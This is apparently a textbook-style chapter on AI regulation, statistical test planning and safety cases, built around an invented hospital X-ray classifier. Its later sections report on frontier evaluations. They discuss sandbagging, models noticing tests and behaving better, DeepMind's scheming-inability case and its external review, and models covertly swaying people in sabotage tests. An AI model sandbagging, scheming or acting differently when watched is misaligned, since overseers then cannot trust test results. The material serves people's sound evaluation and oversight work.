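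OpenAI's framework matches California's law less closely in other places. OpenAI describes severe harm as including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while California also counts serious injuries towards the 50. The framework covers internal use only "in some cases" and has no schedule for the summaries that California requires. OpenAI may well send them anyway, but a compliance officer at another company who used the framework as a checklist would miss that duty.

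### The X-ray classifier

The hospital lab can rule out most of the entries in the table with a short calculation. A typical image classifier needs roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ operations to process one training image once. With 100,000 images and 50 passes through them, training takes about 10¹⁷ operations, which is a millionth of the EU's threshold for general-purpose models and a billionth of California's. The classifier also has no hacking ability, so the executive order is irrelevant. That leaves the rules for high-risk systems and medical devices.

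If the hospital is in the EU, software that informs a diagnosis normally needs a notified body's assessment under the device law. That requirement would also make the classifier high-risk under Annex I. The device law exempts hospitals that make devices for their own patients, but only if no equivalent product on the market meets those patients' needs. Companies already sell software that flags collapsed lungs, so the hospital would have to explain why it can't use one of them.

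Even if the exemption holds, Annex III includes systems for the triage of emergency patients, and a queue that sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans could well be one. The lab should plan for that earlier date, 2 December 2027. If the classifier goes live this winter, before that date, the AI Act's high-risk duties will apply only after a significant change in its design. Retraining it on new images with a lower threshold might be such a change. A public hospital may have to comply by August 2030 even without such a change. The device law already applies, so winter is still a tight deadline.

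In the US, the FDA has a category for software that moves suspicious scans up a radiologist's queue, and reviews it through the 510(k) route. The duty to apply depends on commercial distribution, so it is less clear whether a hospital using its own software must apply. The lab can ask the FDA questions before applying, through the Q-Submission programme, and should get the answer in writing. For a trial on patients, the lab also needs an ethics board to decide whether the risk is high enough to require the FDA's permission.

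If the hospital sent the weights to another hospital, it would lose its EU exemption for devices made in-house, and its argument in the US that it isn't distributing a device would become much weaker. The chief medical officer should therefore treat a request to share the weights as a new release, even if the file is identical.

### Better evidence or more paperwork

People who favour legal duties can point out that voluntary model cards rarely cover limitations or security, both of which Annex IV requires. The person who signs a test report also has a reason to check it, and a published framework lets outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises.

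One argument against these requirements is that duplicate work takes time away from finding out where the system fails. In the recitals to its amendments, the EU concedes that compliance was a heavier burden than expected, and it looks for ways to avoid duplicate testing, documentation and reporting. People may also put filler in required fields, so a complete form can still contain little useful information.

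The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the White House's framework is secret, so the public can't see the criteria or the reasoning behind a result. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials also told the federal AI testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. One reason to keep some of this private is that developers could train their models to pass a published test, but that doesn't explain why the list of participants or the rules for access should be secret.

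The high-risk duties in the EU haven't started, so nobody can yet measure whether they improve the evidence. Whether they do will probably depend largely on what the reader of a document has the power to do. An FDA reviewer can refuse an application, and a notified body can examine the test data. In California, developers publish a transparency report when they release the model, and no official has to approve it first. Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the groups on whom a system will be used, but a reader needs access to the test set to check how many patients each figure is based on.

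## Planning the tests and reading the results

The hospital lab has a scope statement, a development record and a list of applicable laws, but it doesn't yet know whether the classifier is good enough for the emergency department. It needs a test plan, and it should finish the plan before anyone runs the classifier on the test images, because people who have already seen a score tend to find reasons to accept it.

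### From possible failures to acceptance criteria

The plan begins with the failures that could hurt someone. The engineer, a radiologist and an emergency nurse can list most of them in an afternoon, and the development record's entry on known failures adds others. For each one, they ask whom it would harm, how often it might happen and whether anyone would notice in time. If the model doesn't flag a collapsed lung, the image waits its turn in the queue, as it does today. An image may go unread until somebody asks for it if the queue software loses it, so that failure also needs a test, even though it is unrelated to the model's accuracy.

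The lab sets an acceptance criterion for every serious failure, a result that the system must reach before the approver may accept it. The main measures are sensitivity, the share of collapsed lungs that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of images without a collapsed lung that it does not flag.

| Failure | Test material | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses a collapsed lung | At least 150 cases without a chest drain | The lower end of the 95% interval for sensitivity is 90% or more |
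| It does worse on bedside images | At least 30 of those cases | It flags 85% or more |
| False flags fill the queue | At least 2,500 consecutive images without a collapsed lung | Specificity is 95% or more |
| The software loses an image | 300 images, on the complete system | All 300 appear in the queue |
| The software scores a child's image | 100 images of patients under 18 | All 100 stay unscored |
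| Chest drains cause extra flags | Every image with a drain in the test period | No limit; the tester reports the number per day |

The chief medical officer and the radiologists set the 90% minimum by judgment rather than calculation, and the plan records their reasons. A radiologist still reads every image, so a miss delays a diagnosis rather than preventing it, which is a reason to accept a lower minimum. But missed cases end up at the back of the queue, where the reading may be less careful. If the hospital wanted to leave unflagged images unread, 90% would be far too low, because one collapsed lung in ten could go unseen.

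### What to register before the run

A plan guards against later changes only if the lab can prove when it wrote the plan. In preregistration, testers file a dated copy where they cannot edit it unnoticed. The hospital lab could use a public registry or send the plan to the outside radiologist who will review the file.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a checklist for AI tests, built from 730 recommendations in 52 papers. Under this checklist, testers should register their hypotheses, analysis plan and thresholds before the run, along with the decision each outcome will lead to, the deviations they will allow and the score they expect compared with a baseline. The checklist also covers the number of cases and how testers will handle multiple comparisons and the temptation to stop when the numbers look good.

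Writing down the expected score before the test can help reveal errors. If the hospital's statistician has written down 94% and the test gives 99.5%, she will look for a leak between the training and test images before she believes the result. Allowed deviations cover problems such as a file that won't open. If the plan counts an unreadable image as a miss, nobody can drop such images afterwards.

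Public records rarely show this kind of planning. Reuel and colleagues assembled about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found no link to a preregistration for any of them. They filled the database largely by automatic extraction, so testers may have preregistered plans that the sources didn't record. The same caution applies to their finding that 96.5% of results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Several organisations reported the same measure in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of those groups the scores differed by more than 5%. Extraction is less likely to explain these disagreements.

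### Keeping the test data apart

The lab has already split the images by patient, but it also has to split them by purpose. The engineer trains on one set and chooses the threshold on another, and the tester tries out the scoring script on a small pilot set. The decisive test uses images from none of these sets.

In the hospital, the statistician keeps the test images and their labels on a drive that the engineer cannot open. Two radiologists label each image without seeing the classifier's score, and a third settles disagreements. The statistician also locks away a second batch as a reserve, because a test set loses value each time its results reach the engineer. If he learns that the classifier missed eight images from one machine and adjusts the classifier to correct for it, those eight images have in effect become training data.

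### Testing on data from elsewhere

External validation means testing on data from a place or time that played no part in development. The scope statement determines which data the lab needs. This classifier is for one hospital, so the decisive test uses images that the hospital took after the last training image. A test at another hospital is still worth doing, because a sharp drop in performance there would suggest that the classifier relies on local practices, which can change.

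The best-known example of what such a test can reveal is a sepsis warning score from Epic, whose record-keeping software many US hospitals use. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used the score despite little independent evidence of its accuracy. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At an alert level within the range Epic recommended, the score caught 33% of the sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. It raised an alert in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right.

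Epic objected that the study left out the tuning that hospitals do before they switch the score on. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own data first. Kamran and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, later found that much of the original score's apparent accuracy came from predictions made after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture were about as accurate as guessing. Chest drains raise the same problem for the X-ray classifier. The sepsis figures describe the old model, so a hospital using the current one needs its own test.

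### Working out whether the classifier passed

The statistician's first test contains 150 collapsed lungs without drains, and the classifier flags 141 of them, or 94%. The criterion applies to the lower end of the 95% interval, the range of true sensitivities that fit the result reasonably well, so the 94% alone doesn't show that the classifier passes.

The plan specifies the Wilson interval, which works better than the simplest formula when a share is close to 100%. The interval contains every possible true sensitivity *s* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. The standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of cases. For 141 detected cases out of 150, the interval runs from 89.0% to 96.8%. The classifier fails because a true sensitivity just under 90% could have produced this result.

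The lab could have worked out the pass mark beforehand. With a limit of 90%, the observed share must be at least 0.90 + 1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10/*n*). For 150 cases that is 94.8%, or 143 catches, so the classifier fell two short.

The classifier failed because 150 cases were too few to rule out a sensitivity below 90%, so it may still be good enough. The lab leaves the release unchanged and plans a fresh test on the reserve, which holds 250 cases. The classifier flags 235 of them, again 94%, and the interval now runs from 90.3% to 96.3%. This is a pass, but the classifier would have failed if it had flagged only 234.

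With better planning, the result would have depended less on chance. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 94% passes a 250-case test only a little more than half the time. The test would need about 390 cases to give it an 80% chance of passing. If 5% of images show a collapsed lung, the lab has to collect and label about 7,800 images to find that many.

### Why the lab should not add cases to a failed test

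Adding cases to the first test would have taken less work, but a lab that does this keeps going until the numbers happen to look good. If the classifier had caught the next 16 cases, it would have passed with a total of 157 out of 166.

Suppose a classifier's true sensitivity is exactly 90%. It has about a 1.4% chance of passing a planned test of 150 cases, and about a 1.8% chance of passing one of 250. But if by luck it gets 141 of the first 150 right, and the lab then checks the total after each new case, it has about a 38% chance of passing at some point within the next 67 cases. The calculation behind the interval assumes that the results don't affect the number of cases, which is false when the lab uses them to decide when to stop.

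A lab that wants to analyze the data twice can plan for this from the start and set a stricter pass mark for each analysis. Running a fresh test is also sound, but it gives the system a second chance to pass, so the report has to include both attempts. The 90% classifier has about a 3% chance of passing at least one of the two tests. Over ten fresh tests of 250 cases each, that chance would rise to about 16%, and an approver who saw only the pass would not know about the other tests.

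### What the flags are worth

Radiologists will notice how often a flag is right, which depends on how many patients have a collapsed lung as well as on the classifier. Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 94% and a specificity of 95%. If 50 of 1,000 images (5%) show a collapsed lung, it flags 47 of them and about 48 of the other 950, so about half the flags are right. If only 20 (2%) do, it flags about 19 of them and 49 of the other 980, so about 28% of the flags are right.

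Labs often add positive cases to a test set to get enough of them, which is fine for measuring sensitivity. But in a set where half the images are positive, about 95% of this classifier's flags would be right. The share would be lower in normal use, where positives are rarer, and a radiologist who had read the 95% figure would soon feel misled. The lab should estimate the share of correct flags from consecutive images in its own emergency department.

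A system that passes every test can still fail in use. If the queue software loses 1% of images, it still has about a 5% chance of handling 300 test images without losing one (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). By the rule of three, after *n* trials with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. In a department that takes 200 images a day, a 1% rate means two lost images daily. If the hospital can't accept that, it needs a longer test or a daily count that compares the images taken with the images in the queue.

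### Subgroups and hard conditions

A system can pass overall and still fail for one group. The 235 catches could have been 196 of 200 standing patients (98%) and only 39 of 50 bedside patients (78%), so the plan has a separate criterion for bedside patients. In the invented test, the classifier catches 46 of the 50 bedside patients (92%) and meets that criterion.

The report should always give the counts behind a percentage. If the classifier caught all nine patients from one machine, its sensitivity would be 100%, but the lower end of the interval would be only 70%. Checking many groups can instead make a result look bad by luck. If each of ten groups has a 5% chance of this, there is about a 40% chance that it will happen to at least one. The plan should therefore name the few groups that decide the outcome, and the tester can report the rest as leads to follow up.

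Ordinary images seldom include the hardest conditions, so testers have to look for them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) use the example of a traffic-sign detector for cars in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the setting the detector was made for. A rare European sign is within that setting but hardly appears in the training images. The detector may also fail to learn a particular sign because of how its developers trained it.

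The X-ray lab needs a different test for each of these situations. The software should refuse to score a child's image, so the tester checks that it does. Large air blisters in the lung can look like a collapse but are rare, so a radiologist searches the archive for examples. The tester collects new examples of skin folds, which the development record lists as a known failure.

### Who runs the decisive tests

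For safety-critical systems, Hodge and colleagues require independent testers to check the model before deployment. In the hospital, that means the statistician installs the release herself, checks its fingerprint and runs the whole system. If it fails, the developers either gather more data or redefine the requirements.

Changing a requirement after a failed test is sometimes right, but it is an easy way to turn a fail into a pass. If the hospital lowered its limit from 90% to 88% after the first test, the file should show both numbers and the date of the change. The approver can then ask whether the reason for the change would have been convincing before the test. Like the list of training runs, the list of test runs should include those that failed or stopped early, with the version tested and the cause.

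Frontier companies run most of their own tests. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, with outside testers contributing in some areas. Readers need to know the terms of such outside work. For Claude Opus 5.5, released later that month, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks. METR was not paid, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic accurately described the findings as consistent with its own judgement about automated research, but this is a much weaker claim than verification.

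Outside testers may also depend on what the developer tells them. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on trends from earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Testers may also not see the final version. The November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 includes observations that METR (2026) made on 23 September about a snapshot that another METR report calls "Model 3 Early". A release file should list what changed between the tested snapshot and the release.

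### Tests for dangerous abilities

Developers test general-purpose models for some abilities they hope not to find, such as helping to make a biological weapon, breaking into computers or running a covert influence campaign. Unlike in the hospital, a low score on these tests supports release, so a careless tester who misses an ability makes the model look safer than it is.

A model can score low because it refuses the task, lacks a tool, runs out of time or gives a correct answer in a format that the scoring script rejects. It may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers therefore give the model good tools, skilled users and repeated attempts. They often use a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. In their checklist, Reuel and colleagues ask how testers count refusals and malformed answers, and how they would detect sandbagging.

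A model can fail a test many times and still have the ability being tested, which a single success would demonstrate. By the rule of three, 300 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Tests can also become too easy. In June 2026, METR gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Claude Mythos 5 (METR, 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, and would have needed more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

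Anthropic had a similar problem with its test of influence campaigns. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range the company associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and seemed too easy to show differences between strong models. Both are good reasons to doubt a high score. But Anthropic knew before the run that the targets would be simulated, so it could have decided in advance how to respond to a score in that range, such as by running a harder test or adding safeguards until one exists.

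### A biology test from November 2026

The system card for Mythos 5.2 reports an exercise on biological and chemical risks in which people used the model to work on difficult research problems. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. One scenario was about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other was about rare earths. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario, thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

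The card also reports that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the higher of the company's two thresholds for these risks, which concerns help with novel weapons.

Mowshowitz agrees with that conclusion but wants to know what score would have crossed the threshold. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether 15 days is close to the limit. He also doubts that the method would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

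Graders estimated the 15 days; it is not a measurement of how long a team without the model took. Thirteen out of 16 gives a Wilson interval from 57% to 93%, and people who worked in teams may have influenced one another's answers. The teams also had significant practical problems with the software. If those problems held them back, the feasibility scores may understate what the model can do for a better-equipped team.

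A threshold doesn't have to be a score. Scores are hard to set for an ability that nobody has measured before, and a bad one could be worse than none. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic pointed out that the model had not improved on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Before the next test, a developer could register a list of such weaknesses and how many would have to disappear before it treated the threshold as crossed.

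### Models that recognise a test

All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as in use. A capable language model may notice that it is being tested and behave better, or hide an ability. Counting how often it mentions a test is not enough to show how often it notices one. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports Anthropic's finding that the model mentioned tests less than its predecessor did, but could often tell them from real use without saying so. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

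Anthropic had an investigator examine Mythos 5.2 with tools that read its internal states, and a second model scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that Mythos was aware of being tested. A score of 6 or more meant that this belief was linked to a concrete choice. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts reached that score, up from 32% for Opus 5. But the model's card has little or nothing on how its behaviour changed, or by how much.

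How often a model flags a scenario as a possible test matters less than whether its behavior then changes. If it notes that a scenario looks artificial but makes the same choice it would have made otherwise, the test is still useful. If it drops a harmful plan because the scenario looks like a test, the safety score is too high. Testers could run pairs of scenarios that differ only in how artificial they look and compare the model's behavior. They could register in advance how large a difference would make them discard the result.

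## Building the safety argument and having it reviewed

The hospital's classifier has passed its main test by flagging 235 of 250 collapsed lungs. The chief medical officer has to decide whether patients will be safe when the classifier sets the order in which radiologists read X-rays. That also depends on how long a missed case waits in the queue, which the test plan doesn't measure.

Roboticists face the same gap between a test result and a decision. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that learn, points out that lab tests usually restrict the objects, task length and behaviour of people nearby, all of which vary in use. The survey therefore ties every claim about a system to one configuration, task, environment and body of evidence.

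In a safety case, the lab writes down the reasoning that connects the two.

### The parts of a safety case

The top claim is what the lab wants the approver to believe. "The classifier is safe" would be useless as a top claim, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong. A good one names the version, the setting and the harm. Below it come subclaims, smaller statements that would together make the top claim true, each with its own evidence. The lab also lists what it assumes and which changes would end the case's validity. For the X-ray queue, a small safety case could look like this:

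| Part | Text | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | With release 1.3 in use as the scope statement describes, no collapsed lung waits more than an hour for a radiologist to read the image. | The three subclaims below |
| Subclaim: flagged cases | The classifier flags at least 90% of collapsed lungs, and a radiologist reads flagged images within 20 minutes. | 235 of 250 flagged in the test; a timed rehearsal with 50 planted flags |
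| Subclaim: missed cases | A radiologist reads every unflagged image within an hour. | Reading log for the past three months, with a longest wait of 52 minutes |
| Subclaim: lost images | If the software loses an image, staff find and read it within an hour. | 300 of 300 test images reached the queue; a count every half hour of images taken and images queued |
| Assumptions | A radiologist is on duty at all hours. The department takes at most 250 images a day. | Staff rota; image counts for the past year |
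| End of validity | A new release, a change in the rota, more than 250 images in a day, any wait of over an hour, or 12 months from approval. | |

The case also needs a written reason why the subclaims are enough. Here, the software can flag an image, leave it unflagged or lose it, and there is a subclaim for each of these outcomes. Without a written reason, a reader can easily miss a gap between the subclaims.

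Because the top claim is narrow, its omissions are easy to see. Every flag delays other patients, some of whom have urgent conditions the classifier doesn't look for. The lab needs a separate claim about those patients.

### Breaking the case with one defeater

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would break a step of the argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone that "can safely fly in current wind conditions", unless it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up. Starting a defeater with "unless" is useful because the critic then has to name a specific circumstance.

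Suppose the outside radiologist reviewing the hospital's file objects that the night radiologist might read only the flagged images and leave the rest until morning. The hospital can't rule this out from its reading log, which covers a period when no images were flagged and radiologists had no easy way to tell which could wait. With the classifier running, a tired radiologist on a busy night has a reason to treat unflagged images as routine. A collapsed lung that the classifier misses at one in the morning might then wait until seven.

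This would happen fairly often. If the department takes 200 images a day, 2% of them show a collapsed lung and a quarter of those arrive at night, the department sees one such case per night. A classifier that misses 6% of cases will miss a night-time case about once every 17 nights.

The top claim has failed, although every test result in the file is still correct. The lab could switch the flags off at night and narrow the claim to match, or have the queue software move any image to the front once it has waited 40 minutes. The second option makes a new release under the scope statement. The safety case shows that the tester has to repeat the queue tests but can keep the sensitivity result, because the weights, the image script and the threshold are the same. The change also creates a possible new defeater, because on a very busy night so many images may reach the 40-minute limit that moving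 them to the front no longer helps.

The lab should keep a record of each defeater. Gohar and colleagues drew 16 criteria for such records from 46 papers. Under these criteria, the lab records who raised the defeater and with what expertise, which version and component it concerns, why it matters, what the lab did about it, how much risk remains and what would reopen the question. Gohar and colleagues would also keep the arguments that the lab rejected. If somebody later proposes to cut the night shift, the lab can check whether it dismissed a defeater because that shift existed. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format on two example systems but have not yet tested it with users.

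### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Few frontier developers have published a full safety case that outsiders can examine in detail. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for the internal use of its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The case concerned scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming even if its aims were bad, and did not try to show that they were good.

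The argument has two premises. The first is that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and at least a basic awareness of its own situation, such as how people oversee it, to cause severe harm. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities, based on its poor performance on tasks designed to measure them. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not have caused severe harm by scheming.

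DeepMind used a comparison with employees to argue that an AI would need stealth to sabotage or take over a company. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from doing so, and DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill.

### How six outsiders reviewed it

In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues published a review of this argument, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or roughly four person-months. The team had experience in system safety, machine learning, AI testing and governance, though for some it was their first safety case. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases that Bloomfield had helped to develop.

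Each reviewer began by reading the case alone and writing down doubts, so that nobody would adopt a colleague's view. The team then checked what the case covered and which decision it supported. Since DeepMind had not published a description of the deployed system, the reviewers drew up their own. It listed 11 components, including the model, its memory, its tools, the safety monitors and the people who approve its work. DeepMind's tests covered only the model.

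Two reviewers checked the logic. Each took one branch of the argument, listed defeaters for every step, and then criticised the other's list. Others read the sources DeepMind cited and assessed how strongly each test result supported its claim. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments that the original case does not justify deployment.

Between them, the reviewers found many of the problems on their first reading. A small lab can copy that step with few resources by giving the safety case to several people with different backgrounds and comparing their doubts before they discuss it.

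### Problems with the scope

The reviewers praised the case for its clear top claim, which avoids the harder problem of proving that a model's aims are good. They also found the tests thoughtful and commended DeepMind for publishing them and for being unusually open about the argument's structure and some of its weaknesses. However, they could not work out exactly what the case covered.

DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in its safety case, and in another paper it had left the exact threshold for society to decide. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they defined it as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

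The extent of internal deployment was also unclear. The term could have meant use by DeepMind's own teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search. A mistake by a model that can change Chrome could affect billions of people, so the same test results might justify deployment within DeepMind but not across Google.

DeepMind also didn't firmly say how long the case would stay valid. It expected the case to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable result that would end it sooner. The reviewers considered this a fundamental problem because the case depends on what the model can't do, while the company is working to make its models better at planning and understanding their surroundings. A useful limit would be a test score, a new tool or a wider group of users that triggers a fresh assessment.

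It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites it, but a later DeepMind framework describes the company's approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision. If DeepMind meant it only as a research sketch, several of the gaps they found are less serious.

### The premise that accidents contradict

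In its comparison with employees, DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers' most damaging finding was that some ordinary accidents are counterexamples.

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone were at least $2 billion. Access to a channel that reached millions of machines, and controls that failed to stop one bad change, were enough to cause the damage without anyone at CrowdStrike hiding anything. The reviewers' other main example is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. That loss is below their $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is the stronger example.

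DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm, since CrowdStrike's staff meant no damage. But oversight that misses an honest mistake could also miss a deliberate change that looks like one. A model with similar access might therefore need much less stealth than a top human has to cause harm. DeepMind could still defend the argument by showing that Gemini had no such access, which is why the missing description of the deployment matters so much.

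DeepMind labelled its evidence for the premise as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat model in the paper, only a short paragraph that makes the comparison.

The awareness requirement had a similar weakness. A model may not need to work out its situation if staff put the relevant facts in its instructions, or if it can use leaked passwords or has overly broad access. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to show that Gemini lacked both stealth and awareness, because showing that it lacks one is enough only if severe harm requires both.

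### How far the tests support the conclusion

The reviewers weighed each test result by asking whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. Gemini's failures moderately supported the claim that it lacked the stealth of top humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. The reviewers reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. They found the exercise useful because it made them look closely at the evidence, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

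They had doubts mainly because DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and because the model might do better with the tools and memory that staff give it in daily work.

The reviewers add that the most safety-critical industries typically require failure probabilities of around one in a billion. By the rule of three, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to support that figure by testing alone. Few would demand this of a chatbot, but the reviewers argue that when a system could cause severe harm, developers also need other kinds of evidence, such as controls on what the model can change and proof that the company keeps to them.

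The reviewers used DeepMind's own results to counter the argument about human oversight. In DeepMind's tests of whether models could sabotage decisions, models swayed people undetected between 35% and 56% of the time. The reviewers also expected oversight to weaken as models produce more work than people can check.

### What the reviewers could not see

Barrett and colleagues worked mainly from public documents. They had no list of the teams using Gemini, no details of how the oversight operated and no hazard log (a table of possible failures with their causes and severity). Google may have some of this material internally. The review therefore shows that the public argument doesn't support its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous.

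DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The review's main text includes no reply to the findings. With closer contact, the reviewers could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing documents and started again. Instead, they spent part of their four person-months reconstructing what DeepMind might have meant.

They recommend that developers state which decision a safety case supports, which parts of the case are weakest and what evidence would overturn it. If some evidence must stay confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers.

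### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has had that kind of access at Anthropic. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR reviewed the version of 11 February and then a changed version it received on 3 March. It promised a further update if the public text changed in ways that affected its opinions.

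A revised report does not always satisfy the reviewer. METR updated its review of the February 2026 risk report to cover changes that Anthropic was expected to make, but it maintained its criticism.

Anthropic's August 2026 report is closer to a formal safety case. Its section on misalignment (models pursuing unintended aims) contains eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could occur, and readers need to see this kind of completeness claim stated. The section also lists limitations that serve as defeaters (reasons the argument could fail), such as the possibility that models are better at covert action than Anthropic believes.

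METR reviewed two sections of that report under different terms. For the misalignment section, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had access only to the internal version of the report, and they call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

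In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". METR then reviewed the section of Anthropic's Risk Report on automated research, using the private version of the report and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, a disagreement that an overall verdict alone would have hidden.

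More access also meant METR had more to keep secret. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

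Anyone can check the CrowdStrike objection against DeepMind's paper, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central evidence about automated research at Anthropic. Both kinds of review are useful, because METR can find out what a company knows, and a review of public documents can find errors in reasoning that any reader can verify.

### When Anthropic must seek a review

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* requires an external review only when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is significantly redacted. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research, and a report counts as significantly redacted if outsiders could not meaningfully judge its conclusions from the public version. Whether a review is required therefore depends largely on Anthropic's judgement, and METR's doubt about the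 early warning threshold shows that reviewers can read the same evidence differently.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request a review in other cases. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August report. METR reviewed sections of that report anyway, so more outside review takes place than the policy requires.

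When the clause applies, the reviewers must know how safety tests can give misleading results. Their organisation cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people involved cannot have close personal relationships with anyone there. The Trust approves the choice of reviewers. They receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. This gives them more freedom than METR had in October, when Anthropic could have vetoed its review.

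The reviewer must assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, and state any disagreements with it. The reviewer must also assess whether the redactions are justified and whether any of them are relevant to those disagreements.

The clause does not let reviewers veto the models, and their comments may arrive after the company has acted. Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer approve the report before it goes to the board and the Trust, and reviewers get it within a week of them. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. METR's two reviews of the August report came out about ten and twelve weeks after it, too late for anyone deciding in August whether to rely on it, though they could still improve the next report.

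### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

A lab usually writes a safety case because it wants to release a system. The writers therefore know which conclusion they need, and may collect evidence for it and explain away evidence against it. A clear diagram can then make a weak argument look rigorous.

The DeepMind case partly supports this objection. DeepMind had itself identified several of the defeaters the reviewers listed, including that a model can act faster than its overseers and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. It still expected its conclusion to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate those risks or explain why they were acceptable.

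Authors sometimes change their conclusions. The blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" in its previous report to "low". But the company could still continue with a "low" rating, so this is only modest evidence that authors will reach a conclusion that goes against their interests.

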